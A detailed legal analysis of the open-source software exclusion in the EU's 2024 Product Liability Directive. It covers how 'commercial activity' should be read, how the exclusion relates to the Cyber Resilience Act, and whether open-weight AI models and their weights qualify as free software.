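# The open-source software exemption in the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive

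## Strict product liability and the wording of the exclusion

Product liability law makes the producer of a defective product pay for the injury or damage it causes. Since 1985, the European Union's product liability rules have been based on a directive, a kind of EU law that member states must write into their own national law. Liability is strict (no-fault), so the injured person does not have to show that anyone was careless. In October 2024 the EU adopted a replacement, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). It covers products that first reach the EU market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

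Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software from the directive if it is "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity". Free and open-source software is software whose makers share the source code openly and which anyone may use, study, modify and redistribute. The directive does not define commercial activity. The meaning of the phrase matters a good deal because ordinary products contain large amounts of code that was given away, and because companies as well as volunteers give code away.

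### What a manufacturer is liable for

Under Article 10(1), a claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person may legitimately expect. To decide this, courts consider foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements and any ability of the product to keep learning after its release.

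Claimants can rarely prove a defect in software they didn't develop, so the Directive eases their burden of proof. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. If it doesn't, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes one if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Defendants may rebut all of these presumptions.

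Only natural persons can claim, and only for the damage that Article 6 lists: death and personal injury (medically recognised psychological harm included), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The defective product itself does not count, nor does property that the owner uses exclusively for work. For data the line is stricter, and any professional use shuts them out. Pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability on their own, according to recital 24. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs in the preamble of an EU law. They guide interpretation but do not bind as articles do.)

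This leaves out much of the harm that bad software does. A shop whose website goes offline for a week because of a bug has no claim under the directive, though a patient injured by a bug in an insulin pump's dosing code does. Gerhard Wagner, a professor of private law at Humboldt University in Berlin, argues that even the new protection for data may matter little in practice, because people can often restore lost files, such as holiday photographs, from a copy, and when they can't, the loss is seldom financial (Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*).

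The new directive drops the €500 threshold for property damage and the option for states to cap a producer's total liability. Article 15 also bars contract terms that limit liability towards the injured person. Open-source licences typically disclaim all warranties and liability, but this disclaimer would have no effect against an injured person. A volunteer subject to the directive would therefore face uncapped liability that they could not exclude by contract, which is the practical reason for having an exclusion.

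Whether the 1985 directive covered software was long disputed. It applied to "all movables" and to electricity, and some lawyers held that a program counted only when it came on a disk. Article 4(1) of the new directive settles this by listing software as a product. Under recital 13, this applies whether the user installs the software, reaches it through the cloud or subscribes to it as a service, but "mere source code" remains information and not a product. The developer is therefore a manufacturer, the directive's term for anyone who develops or produces a product, has it made, or presents it under their own name.

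Under Article 3, member states may not adopt stricter or more lenient rules than the directive's unless it allows them to. A state could not, for example, widen the exclusion to all open-source software. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which gives binding interpretations of EU law, enforced the same principle under the 1985 directive. Wagner (2026) recalls in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, his written opinion for the German parliament, that the court ruled against France because its implementing law departed from that directive where no departure was allowed.

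### Dates and national laws

As first published, Article 2(1) applied the directive to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", but under Article 21 the 1985 directive continues to apply only to products placed on the market before 9 December. Neither directive would have covered a product placed on the market on that day. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published on 7 May, fixed this by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026". The date of the harm does not affect which directive applies. If a program reached the market in November 2026 and injures someone in 2028, the 1985 directive governs the claim, and it is disputed whether software is a product under that directive.

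Member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass laws implementing the directive, and many were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's Bundestag then scheduled a vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the act passed that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). It covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria closed a consultation on its draft on 12 November but still had no government bill in parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

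If a state misses the deadline, an injured person there cannot sue a manufacturer under the directive itself, because a directive does not apply directly between private parties. The national courts must interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may not be able to go very far if that law does not cover software.

### Article 2(2) and recital 14

The Commission's proposal of 28 September 2022 dealt with open-source software only in recital 13. According to the recital's first sentence, the directive should not apply to software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The second sentence added that this was "in particular the case" for software that people share openly and may freely use, modify and redistribute. Under the third, the directive should apply to software supplied for a price, or for personal data put to certain uses. Parliament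 and Council made the first sentence binding by turning it into Article 2(2), and rewrote the rest as recital 14.

The most consequential change from the Commission's draft is that the final text separates openness from non-commercial supply. The draft used openness as its leading example of non-commercial supply, so a reader could conclude that openly shared software was non-commercial more or less by nature. In the final text, openness determines only whether a program is free and open-source software, and the program must also be outside the course of a commercial activity to qualify for the exemption.

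Recital 14 describes open-source software first by what users can do with it (access, use, modify and redistribute it, including modified versions) and then by its licence, which must allow "anyone the freedom to run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve" it. The exclusion's stated purpose is to avoid hampering innovation or research. The European Parliament and Council added a legal explanation that was not in the Commission's draft, that products developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity are "by definition not placed on the market".

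The next three statements describe who is exempt. Developing free software, or contributing to it, does not count as making it available on the market. Neither does providing it on an open repository, unless that happens in the course of a commercial activity. Supply by a non-profit organisation does not, in principle, take place in a business-related context, with the same exception. The second and third statements are close to circular, because they favour repositories and non-profits by default but make the outcome depend on "in the course of a commercial activity", the phrase that needed explaining.

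The statement on contributors has no such reservation, and it may cover more than non-commercial software. It concerns contributions to "such software", and the next sentence, on repositories, uses the same words. If they meant only non-commercial software, the proviso in that next sentence would be pointless, so they must mean free and open-source software in general. It would follow that an engineer whose employer pays her to fix a bug in a public project does not make the project available on the market by submitting the fix. This is an inference from the drafting, and no court has endorsed it.

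Recital 14 ends with the only concrete test of commercial supply, almost unchanged from the 2022 draft. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges for the software, or collects personal data and uses them for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

Germany's version stays close to the directive. The federal government's bill of February 2026, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), puts the exclusion into the definition of a product. Section 2(1) no. 3 covers software "with the exception of" free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business activity (*Geschäftstätigkeit*). On its own, this exclusion would have left the software's author open to liability as a component maker, because under section 4(1) the maker of a defective component can be liable even if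 the component is not itself a product, as with a digital service that a device depends on. The drafters therefore added a sentence to section 4(1) that rules out this liability.

Wagner found in his opinion for the Bundestag that the German wording is in line with the directive. Other states probably have little reason to depart from the text either. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a tracker updated in August 2026, lists the points on which national laws diverge, including distributor liability, disclosure and compensation for pain and suffering. The exclusion is not on that list or among the divergences that Reed Smith picked out.

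### "Developed or supplied"

The German bill also copies the "or" in Article 2(2), the weakest word in that provision. Taken literally, it exempts open-source software if either its development or its supply is non-commercial. If a hobbyist wrote an open-source program at weekends and a company then sold it for €50 a copy, the program would stay outside the directive because its development was not commercial. The company would owe nothing under the directive to a customer injured by the program.

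The literal reading can't be right, and several parts of the directive count against it. The price test in recital 14 depends on how the software reaches the user, regardless of who wrote it. Under recital 15, a manufacturer that builds non-commercial free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software. Recital 15 strictly concerns the larger product, so a defendant could reconcile it with the literal reading. But the company would then be liable for the code if it shipped it inside a router and not if it sold it alone, and it is hard to think of a reason for such a rule.

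Recital 16, on digital manufacturing files such as designs for 3D printers, is better evidence. It extends liability to a file "developed or supplied in the course of a commercial activity". If either is enough for liability, a file is excluded only when it was neither developed nor supplied commercially. Article 7(c) of the 1985 directive worked the same way, freeing a producer from liability if he proved that he had neither made the product for an economic purpose nor made or distributed it in the course of his business.

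Wagner reads the "or" as "and" without saying so, paraphrasing the exclusion as covering software "developed and supplied" outside a commercial activity. This reading resolves the problem of the reseller, but it can also deny the exclusion to a charity that distributes a program at no charge. Many free programs contain code that companies paid for, so part of their development was commercial.

Wagner's own account of the exclusion's purpose offers a better solution. He writes that the privilege belongs to private developers as a group of people, not to open-source software as a type of product. On that view, a court would examine each defendant's own activity separately. The hobbyist would be exempt, the company that sells the hobbyist's program would be liable, and the charity would be exempt unless its own supply is commercial. The "or" in the exclusion then causes no problem, since some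 people only write code and others only distribute it.

This analysis is not settled law. No court can yet have applied Article 2(2) to a product, because the directive does not cover products that reached the market before 9 December 2026. The person-by-person reading also fits the wording imperfectly, because Article 2(2) excludes software, not persons. The fit is worse in Germany, where the exclusion is part of the definition of a product. A German judge would have to treat the same code as a product when the company sells it but not when its author uploads it. This is odd but workable if "supplied" refers to the particular supply in dispute.

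### Whether the exclusion is needed at all

Wagner doubts that the directive needed Article 2(2). Article 4(7) defines making available on the market as supply for distribution, consumption or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. Someone who gives software away outside any commercial activity therefore does not make it available on the market, and the directive would not apply to them even without a special rule.

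The treatment of 3D-printing files supports his view. Neither the directive nor the German bill contains an exclusion for non-commercial files, although recital 16 confines liability to commercial ones. Wagner told the Bundestag that this omission does no harm because the courts will read in the requirement that the files be commercial. If courts can do that for design files, they could have done it for open-source software without an express exclusion.

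Wagner does acknowledge one gap in the definitions. Article 11(1)(a) frees a manufacturer from liability if it proves that it did not place the product on the market, but the definition of placing on the market in Article 4(8) does not mention commercial activity. Wagner calls this omission unexplained and thinks the exclusion would be superfluous if the definitions were corrected.

Article 4(8) already includes a commercial requirement, because it defines placing on the market as "the first making available of a product on the Union market", and Article 4(7) defines making available as a commercial activity. Recital 14 relies on this link when it describes non-commercial free software as not placed on the market "by definition". The Bundesregierung adds in its explanatory notes that both definitions match a 2008 EU decision that supplies standard terms for product legislation, so the link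 between them is not an accident of this directive. Wagner's complaint about Article 4(8) therefore fails, but this strengthens his main argument, because the exclusion adds less if the definitions have no gap.

The remaining difference between the exclusion in Article 2(2) and the defence in Article 11(1)(a) is mostly procedural. Under Article 11(1)(a), the manufacturer must prove that it did not place the product on the market, so the developer loses if the evidence on commercial activity is evenly balanced. Article 2(2) has no rule on proof. A developer could argue that the exclusion limits the scope of the directive, and that a claimant who relies on the directive must show that it applies. The claimant would reply that whoever invokes an exception normally has to prove it, and that the developer is the one who knows where the project's money comes from. National courts will have to decide,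 perhaps with guidance from the CJEU. On the German wording ("with the exception of"), the claimant has the stronger argument, so a developer would be unwise to count on the claimant bearing the burden of proof.

The exclusion has a more certain effect on disclosure and the presumptions of defect, which a claimant can use only in a claim under the directive. If the exclusion were only a defence, a developer could face disclosure requests until the defence succeeded. A developer outside the directive's scope faces neither these requests nor the presumptions, provided the court decides the question of scope first.

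The exclusion may matter more in Germany. The bill defines placing on the market (*Inverkehrbringen*), and the definition includes the commercial requirement. However, its version of the defence is for a manufacturer that has not put the product into circulation (*in Umlauf*), an expression missing from the bill's list of definitions. In ordinary language, a volunteer who uploads a program has put it into circulation. If a court read the defence that way, only the exclusion would protect the volunteer.

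In one respect, the exclusion could also leave developers worse off than a defence would. Recital 8 confines the ban on stricter national rules to matters within the directive's scope, and Article 2(2) takes non-commercial free software out of that scope. On this reading, Article 3 would not prevent a member state from imposing its own no-fault liability on volunteer developers.

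## Commercial activity: when free software counts as business

The directive does not define "commercial activity", but two readings can be inferred from its wording. Under the narrow reading, free software is commercial only if the supplier charges a price or takes personal data in exchange, the two cases that recital 14 names. Under the broad reading, it is commercial whenever the supply forms part of a business, even if the user pays nothing and hands over no data. A company that publishes a free tool to win customers for its paid products is therefore exempt under the narrow reading but not under the broad one.

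### Price and personal data as the whole test

The best support for the narrow reading is the word "therefore" in recital 14. In both of the recital's cases, software is supplied in exchange for something and is "therefore" supplied in the course of a commercial activity. On this wording, the exchange makes the supply commercial, so supplying software without asking for anything in return would not be commercial. The recital also assumes that putting open-source code on a public repository is normally not commercial. That assumption would have much less effect if every upload by a company were an exception.

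Developers could also apply this test themselves, because they know whether they charge for a program and what data it sends back to them. They can't know in advance whether a judge will find that their project has a business character.

The weakness in requiring a price or personal data is that recital 14 makes either one sufficient for commercial supply, but not necessary. Article 4(7) supports the opposite view, because it covers free as well as paid commercial supply and applies to every product. Suppose a drug company gives away a closed-source app that reminds patients to take their pills. The app collects no data, and a bug makes it recommend a double dose. Few people would say the company acted outside its business. But if commercial activity requires a price or data, the company never made the app available on the market and has a complete defence.

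Recital 14 bases the exclusion on the general definition of placing on the market, which includes free supply. This makes it hard to defend the narrow reading by arguing that the recital is special guidance for open-source software, so the phrase may cover less there than elsewhere.

### Supply with a business character

The broad reading relies on Article 4(7) and recital 26, which gives two examples of free supply that the directive covers: products supplied in a sponsoring campaign and products made for a publicly funded service. The European Parliament and Council wrote that such supply "nonetheless has an economic or business character". If a bank hands out bicycle lights with its logo at a race and a battery explodes, the bank can't defend itself by saying the cyclists paid nothing. The same would apply to a company's free software if it promotes the company or helps to sell its other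 products.

Recital 14 gives some support for this, because its phrase about non-profits, "business-related context", also appears in the Blue Guide, the Commission's 2022 handbook on EU product rules. *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a draft from March on a related cybersecurity law, summarises the handbook's test. Commercial activity means providing goods in a business-related context, paid or free, and is judged case by case on the regularity of the supplies, the product's characteristics and the supplier's intentions. The directive's drafters probably took the phrase from the handbook, since recital 12 aligns the directive's definitions with the 2008 decision on which those product rules rest. If so, a price is only one of several signs of commercial supply.

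"Economic or business character" is hardly more precise than "commercial activity", and some of the handbook's factors work badly for open-source software. Volunteer projects often publish new versions every few weeks, so regular supply is weak evidence that a business is behind them. Almost everyone who publishes code also gains something from it. A student lists her library on her CV, and a freelance consultant finds clients through the tool on her website. If any such benefit were enough to make the activity commercial, the exclusion would protect very few people.

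The broad reading still fits the directive better, provided that courts require a real link between the free software and a business. Both examples in recital 26 have such a link. The sponsor gives the product away to promote itself, and the public service needs the product to do its work. Under that requirement, the student is exempt and the consultant is a borderline case.

### The kidney in *Veedfald*

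The question of whether free supply can be business had already arisen under Article 7(c) of the 1985 directive, which gave a defence to producers who acted without an economic purpose and outside the course of business.

In *Veedfald* (2001), the Court of Justice considered whether this defence covered a public hospital. In November 1990 Henning Veedfald was due to receive a kidney from his brother at Skejby hospital in Denmark. Staff prepared the kidney by flushing it with a fluid made in another hospital's dispensary. The fluid was defective, an artery became blocked and the kidney was unusable. The district of Århus, which owned both hospitals, refused to compensate him. It argued that it had not made the fluid for an economic purpose or in the course of business, because taxpayers financed the hospitals entirely.

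The court disagreed. It held that public funding "cannot detract from the economic and business character of that manufacture", and the district had admitted that a private hospital would have been liable in the same circumstances. The court added that the activity was not charitable. A charitable activity would have qualified for the defence.

The new directive has no defence equivalent to Article 7(c), but recital 26 keeps the court's reasoning. It includes the same example of a publicly funded service and nearly the same phrase. So a supplier of free software can't escape liability merely because the user paid nothing. The court's remark about charity helps volunteers and foundations, although the court didn't need it to decide the case.

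The hospital case is a limited guide to software for two reasons. First, it shows that a publicly funded body can be a business, not that public funding makes it one. A university team that publishes its analysis code under a research grant does not become a business because the state pays its salaries. Second, the hospital used the fluid to treat a patient, a service that private hospitals sell, whereas the university team may not be serving anyone in particular.

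The Court of Justice also held that courts must interpret the defences in Article 7 strictly, and claimants will cite this against developers. The ruling does not apply directly to Article 2(2), which limits the directive's scope and is not a defence. But a court could easily extend it, reasoning that the exclusion also takes protection away from injured people.

The old defence was probably harder to satisfy than the new exclusion. A company whose employees had made a product at work could hardly have shown that it did not make the product in the course of its business, whatever its reasons for giving it away. The term "commercial activity" need not cover every such product. The legislators chose a different expression and applied it to supply as well as development.

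### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, which the Parliament and Council signed on the same day as the directive, 23 October 2024, covers open-source software in much more detail. Most of its cybersecurity requirements for software and connected devices apply from December 2027. Its definition of "making available on the market" is almost the same as the directive's, and both include the words "free of charge".

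Recital 18 of the Act, which the compliance company Prighter reproduces in full, covers several points that the directive does not address. Under the recital, providing open-source software that the manufacturer does not monetise is not a commercial activity, regardless of how the software was developed or who financed it. Regular releases do not by themselves make a project commercial, and neither does money or code from manufacturers.

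The Commission approved guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. It is not binding, and its formal adoption was still waiting for translations in October, according to *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. The March draft covers the common ways of earning money from free software. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of the July text, reports the same positions on paid editions, support, donations and personal data.

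A publisher who charges for a program, or for some of its features, places that version on the market. Many companies also offer a free "community" edition with almost the same code. The guidance treats this edition as a different product, which is not on the market because nobody monetises it. An individual has no duties for a free edition, but a company still has some as an open-source software steward, a category the Act created for organisations that sustain software without selling it.

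Paid support does not make the software commercial if users can install the software freely and buy the support separately. The European Commission draft gives the example of a free command-line tool whose publisher also sells training and help with installation. The software does count as commercial if the publisher sells a version that includes technical assistance, even if an equivalent version is free. Under the draft, individuals may still bundle support with the software and charge for it without making it commercial, as long as the price only recovers their costs, including reasonable living expenses.

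Under the draft guidance, a link for voluntary donations does not show an intention to make a profit, even when the donations exceed the cost of the product. This is more generous than the Act's recital 15, which lists donations above that cost as a sign of commercial activity. Donations count as a price when users need to donate to get the software or its essential updates. In one of the draft's examples, software is on the market because its publisher leaves the source code open to everyone but gives ready-to-run versions and guaranteed security fixes only to donors.

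Free software counts as commercial if users must agree to have their personal data processed for purposes beyond security, compatibility or interoperability. The draft's example is a fitness app that uses the data for targeted advertising.

These rules fall between the narrow and broad readings of the directive. They go further than the narrow one by also covering free software through which the publisher sells something else, such as a marketplace app or a VPN (a program that routes internet traffic through a remote server) that offers extra servers for a fee. But unlike the broad reading, they leave out a free edition that only attracts customers to a paid one, even if its publisher released it for that purpose.

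### Whether a court should borrow the Act's answers

The case for borrowing appears strong. The same legislators signed both laws on the same day, and the laws use nearly the same definition and build on the 2008 decision. Recital 4 of the directive calls for coherence with product safety legislation. The two laws also share unusual wording on personal data, including the same three permitted purposes, almost certainly not by coincidence. A developer who has to comply with one law would reasonably expect the same words to mean the same thing in the other.

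Against this, recital 18 limits itself. It introduces both the rule on unmonetised software and the rule on non-profit organisations with the words "for the purposes of this Regulation". The legislators could have put the same rules into the directive and didn't. The March draft of the guidance also states that it "is not applicable to other EU laws". A footnote in the draft even applies the two laws differently to the same code. A company that licenses source code to a customer places a product on the market under the Act, but the Commission considers that the company can't be liable under the directive, because recital 13 excludes "mere source code". (This is a doubtful reading if it covers programs in languages such as Python, which computers can run from their source code. Such a program can injure someone as easily as any other.)

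The laws also serve different purposes. If free software falls outside the Act's market rules, a company that sustains it may still have duties as a steward. The directive has no such middle category. If a court applied the Act's definition of commercial activity under the directive, it would exempt the software without imposing a steward's duties, and a person injured by the software would lose the strict liability claim.

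The Act and the directive conflict on non-profit organisations. Under the Act, the exemption depends on how the organisation uses its earnings. The European Commission draft accordingly exempts a non-profit's browser that earns money from search engine partnerships, provided that all earnings after costs serve non-profit objectives. Under the directive, the exemption depends on how the software is supplied. A foundation that sells an open-source program for €10 a copy and spends every euro on its charitable work is exempt under the Act, but is subject to the directive because it supplies the program for a price under recital 14.

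A court should probably borrow from the Act selectively. The Act is a good guide where the directive uses the same words, as on personal data, and where its answer follows from the directive anyway. For example, the Act treats financing as irrelevant. Recital 14 of the directive provides that contributing to free software is not making it available on the market, and it would be strange if paying somebody else to contribute were. But a court should probably not borrow the general rule that unmonetised software is never commercial, because that would settle the dispute between the two readings with a sentence that the legislators left out of the directive.

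### Six ordinary cases

The outcomes below follow from the directive and do not depend on the Act. Here, "the broad reading" means the version that requires a real link between the free software and a business.

| Case | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Is the outcome clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist's library on a public repository | Exempt | Exempt | Yes |
| A foundation's program, funded by donations | Exempt | Exempt | Yes, if the donations are voluntary |
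| A company's free edition beside a paid one | Free edition exempt, paid edition covered | Both covered | Only for the paid edition |
| Free code with optional paid support | Exempt | Covered if the support is a business | No |
| A free app that requires personal usage data | Covered, unless the data serve only security, compatibility or interoperability | Covered in the same cases, and otherwise if the app serves a business | Yes, if the data have other uses |
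| Code that a company's employees publish | Exempt | Depends on the link to the company's products | No |

The hobbyist and the foundation are exempt because every relevant part of the directive supports that result. For the foundation, recital 14 and the remark about charity in *Veedfald* both support the exemption. It could lose the exemption if it gave security updates only to donors. A donation that users must make to get a working program is a price, so the guidance on the Act and the directive would lead to the same result.

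Whether the app counts as commercial depends on small design choices. Improving features is not one of the three permitted purposes, so a hobbyist who makes users send him identifiable usage logs to help him decide what to build next is a commercial supplier even on the narrow reading. This is harsh for a hobby project, but the word "exclusively" in recital 14 leaves little room for a milder reading. He can avoid this result by collecting only statistics that nobody can trace to a person, since these are not personal data. He can also let users refuse, because it is then hard to say that he supplies the app in exchange for their data. This second argument is less certain, although the Act supports it by making it relevant whether the processing is a condition of use.

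The readings give different results for a free edition of a paid program. Suppose a company publishes a home-automation program in a free edition and a €40 edition, and the same bug in both leaves heaters running and starts fires in two neighbouring houses. On the narrow reading, the neighbour who paid €40 has a strict liability claim and the other has none. The second neighbour has the better argument, because the directive protects people who receive products free of charge, and a free edition that advertises the paid one looks much like the sponsoring campaign in recital 26. Against this, the company could fairly say that it earned nothing from the second neighbour, and the Commission's guidance on the Act treats the free edition as not being on the market.

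Paid support is a closer case. A firm that maintains a free database and lives from support contracts has an obvious business interest in people using the database, but its customers pay for its time, and anyone can use the database without becoming a customer. A court that adopts the broad reading could treat the database as the firm's way of finding customers, or it could follow the guidance and treat the database and the support separately. The size and regularity of the paid work would probably matter, since a volunteer who occasionally charges for an afternoon's help is much closer to a hobbyist than to such a firm.

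Code that employees publish is the hardest case because companies release it for different reasons. If a cloud company releases a free library that works only with its own paid service, the library is part of how it sells the service, so the broad reading of commercial activity covers it. A retailer that publishes an internal tool for resizing images gains little beyond goodwill among programmers. Wagner's view that the exclusion protects private developers would count against both companies. The European Commission's draft guidance on the Act would favour both as long as they do not monetise the code, because it does not treat a free library as placed on the market even when its publisher builds it into a product it sells. Under the directive, the retailer has a good argument for exemption, but the cloud company's argument is weak.

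## Free and open-source software: whether open-weight AI models qualify

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Article 2(2) excludes such a model from the Directive only if the weights are software, the software is free and open-source, and it is developed or supplied non-commercially. Each condition is open to dispute, and no court has confirmed the interpretation below.

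### Whether weights are software

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* does not define software. The drafters left it undefined on purpose, according to the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), a paper by European law professors. Recital 13 counts AI systems as software, but not information such as media files, e-books and "mere source code". A weights file could count as either software or information. It holds only numbers, and it does nothing until a separate program, the inference code, loads it and does the calculations.

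The leading case on information is *Krone*. On 31 December 2016, a regional edition of the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* published an article recommending grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The article mistakenly told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes. One reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service, the paper was only its medium, and the mistake was not a characteristic of the paper itself. The reader could still bring a claim based on fault.

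A developer could compare a weights file to a newspaper, since the content of each does harm only when someone or something else reads it. The directive's wording gives this comparison some support. Recital 13 mentions AI systems but not AI models, and the EU's 2024 AI Act distinguishes the two. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024) explain in *Comparative Global AI Regulation* that a model alone lacks the parts, such as a user interface, that would let people use it as a system. Under Recital 16, digital files as such are not products, except for files that control 3D printers and similar machines. That exception would be unnecessary if every file that controls a machine were software.

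Writers on copyright have made a related distinction between weights and code. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) contrasts weights with object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, because object code mostly comes from text that programmers wrote and weights do not. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) accepts that copyright can protect the code for training and running a model as a computer program, but leaves the status of the weights open. Both papers are weak evidence for how product liability law treats weights, because copyright depends on human authorship and a program can injure someone even if no human wrote it.

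Weights are better classified as software. Recital 13 justifies covering software on the ground that it can cause damage "through its execution", and a computer executes a model by calculating with its weights. The horseradish article could hurt someone only if a reader followed it, whereas a model that steers a wheelchair can cause injury directly, by driving it down a staircase.

Wagner supports this result by reading the source-code sentence narrowly. He reasons that all software runs on source code, so the sentence can't apply when a supplier distributes software, including its source code, to the public. He would limit the sentence to "pure information" like that in *Krone*.

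The European Law Institute applies *Krone* to what an AI system shows its users. If a platform's AI displays a horseradish recipe that another user mistyped, the platform is no more liable than the newspaper was. If the AI writes the faulty recipe itself, the platform is liable as the manufacturer of a defective AI system. Wagner seems less willing to impose liability for bad advice, because he would exclude a smartphone app that gives wrong advice about edible mushrooms. The two positions may be closer than they look, since Wagner is concerned with the meaning of information stored in a file, and a chatbot's answer is not stored anywhere before the model generates it. But if a court extended the mushroom example to chatbots, the developer of an open-weight language model would rarely be liable for what the model writes, even if its weights are software.

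It is easier to argue that a release is software if it includes code as well as weights, as many do, than if it is only a weights file. The licence for *Kimi-K3*, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, defines "Software" as the weights, parameters, configuration files, documentation, and inference and training code. This definition does not bind a court, but Moonshot could hardly claim that it had published only information.

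If a court classed weights as mere information, they would not be a product, and their developer might avoid liability under the directive without needing the exclusion. But Article 4(4) defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", that forms part of a product, so weights inside a robot could still count as a component. The developer could not then rely on Article 2(2), which covers only software, and would have to prove that it never placed the component on the market. A volunteer developer may therefore be safer if weights are classed as software.

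### What counts as a model's source code

Recital 14 requires openly shared source code, which for an ordinary program is the text that programmers write. An AI model has no exact equivalent. Its developers write training and inference code and collect data, and training produces the weights.

On a strict view, the training code and data are the source, and the weights are the finished program. Someone with only the weights can run the model but can't rebuild it, and is unlikely to find out which training data caused a dangerous behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the freedom to "study" the software in recital 14. The words "openly shared" are also relevant. They appear in the Cyber Resilience Act too, and Meshed Insights' *The CRA’s Impetus To Openness* (2025) reports that the legislators added them there deliberately, after checking the effect with open-source communities.

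On a more lenient view, source code is whatever people work on to change a program, which for a model is usually the weights. A programmer who wants a model to answer in Basque can fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of examples, without the original data. Recital 14 doesn't mention data, and downloadable weights serve its aim of protecting research and innovation.

The AI Act supports arguments on both sides. Under its recital 102, a licence is free and open-source if users can "run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve software and data, including models". Recital 14 of the directive uses the same six verbs but applies them only to "the software". A claimant could argue that the legislators knew how to include models and chose not to. The developer could answer that they did not need to mention models separately, because recital 13 already treats AI systems as software.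 The developer's answer is slightly better, but it does not settle whether publishing the weights amounts to sharing the source. A developer who also publishes the training code and data avoids that problem.

### Licences that restrict users or uses

Recital 14 requires freedom for "anyone", so a licence limited to researchers does not qualify, and neither does one that requires large companies to negotiate separate terms.

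Bans on particular uses are harder to judge. The licence of BLOOM, a language model that the BigScience research collaboration released in 2022, prohibits uses such as surveillance and disinformation, according to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026). *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) finds such clauses incompatible with the free-software movement's freedom to run a program for any purpose. Standard open-source licences such as MIT and Apache can't restrict fields of use, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes. Recital 14 omits the words "for any purpose", so a developer could argue that a narrow ban on abuse leaves enough freedom for the licence to qualify. The argument is weak, because the recital otherwise follows the free-software definition closely.

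Requiring users to credit the developer is much less of a problem. The MIT and Apache licences both require users to keep copyright notices, and Recital 102 of the AI Act expressly allows such a condition.

### The AI Act's definition and the Open Source Initiative's

The AI Act has its own exception for open general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 53(2) exempts their providers from some documentation duties. Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, presents this article alongside recital 14 of the directive. For the exception to apply, the licence must allow access, use, modification and distribution. The provider must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, but need not publish the training data. According to recital 104 of the Act, an open release may reveal little about that data.

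The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that approves open-source licences, sets a stricter standard. Its 2024 definition of open-source AI requires the weights, the code for training and evaluating the model and, where possible, the training data, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) warns that Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models would lose the AI Act's exception if regulators adopted this standard. Regulators are unlikely to adopt its data requirement, because Article 53(2) of the Act lists what a provider must publish and does not include training data.

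Licence terms can still disqualify a model. In its July 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the Commission rejects licences that allow only research, set a threshold on the number of users, or require a separate commercial licence for certain uses. It accepts proportionate restrictions that protect safety or fundamental rights.

None of these definitions governs the directive. Article 53(2) of the AI Act determines which AI companies must write certain documents, the guidelines give the Commission's interpretation of that Act, and the Open Source Initiative is a private body. The AI Act was already law when the legislators signed the directive, and recital 13 of the directive uses the Act's definition of "provider", but recital 14 does not draw on the Act.

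A model can qualify for the open-source exemption in either law without qualifying for the one in the other. The AI Act's exception does not cover models with systemic risk, which Chun and colleagues describe as those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 2(2) of the Directive has no such limit, so it could exclude a very powerful model if a volunteer group gave it away. The AI Act's exception also calls for some documentation. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) points out that publishing a model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, is not enough to qualify, and cites an earlier finding that fewer than half of models have a model card, the page that describes them. A model without a card could still meet recital 14 of the Directive, which has no documentation requirement.

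A court will probably look at the AI Act's definition of an open-source model, since nothing else in EU law comes closer to settling which models qualify. But the court has less reason than the Act's drafters had to read the category broadly, because the exemption in Article 2(2) of the Directive can leave an injured person without a claim, whereas Article 53(2) of the AI Act only relieves providers of some documentation duties.

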